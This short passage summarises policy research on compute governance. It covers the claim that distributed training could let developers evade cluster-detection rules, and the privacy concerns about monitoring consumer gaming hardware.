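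*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that developers could use distributed training to evade rules that rely on spotting large clusters, so regulators have to design the rules to detect and prevent such evasion.

Scher and Thiergart warn that closer monitoring could have serious consequences for privacy, because governments might have to monitor consumers' own hardware if ordinary gaming chips could contribute to a large run. They think whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice an attempt to gather enough of those chips.
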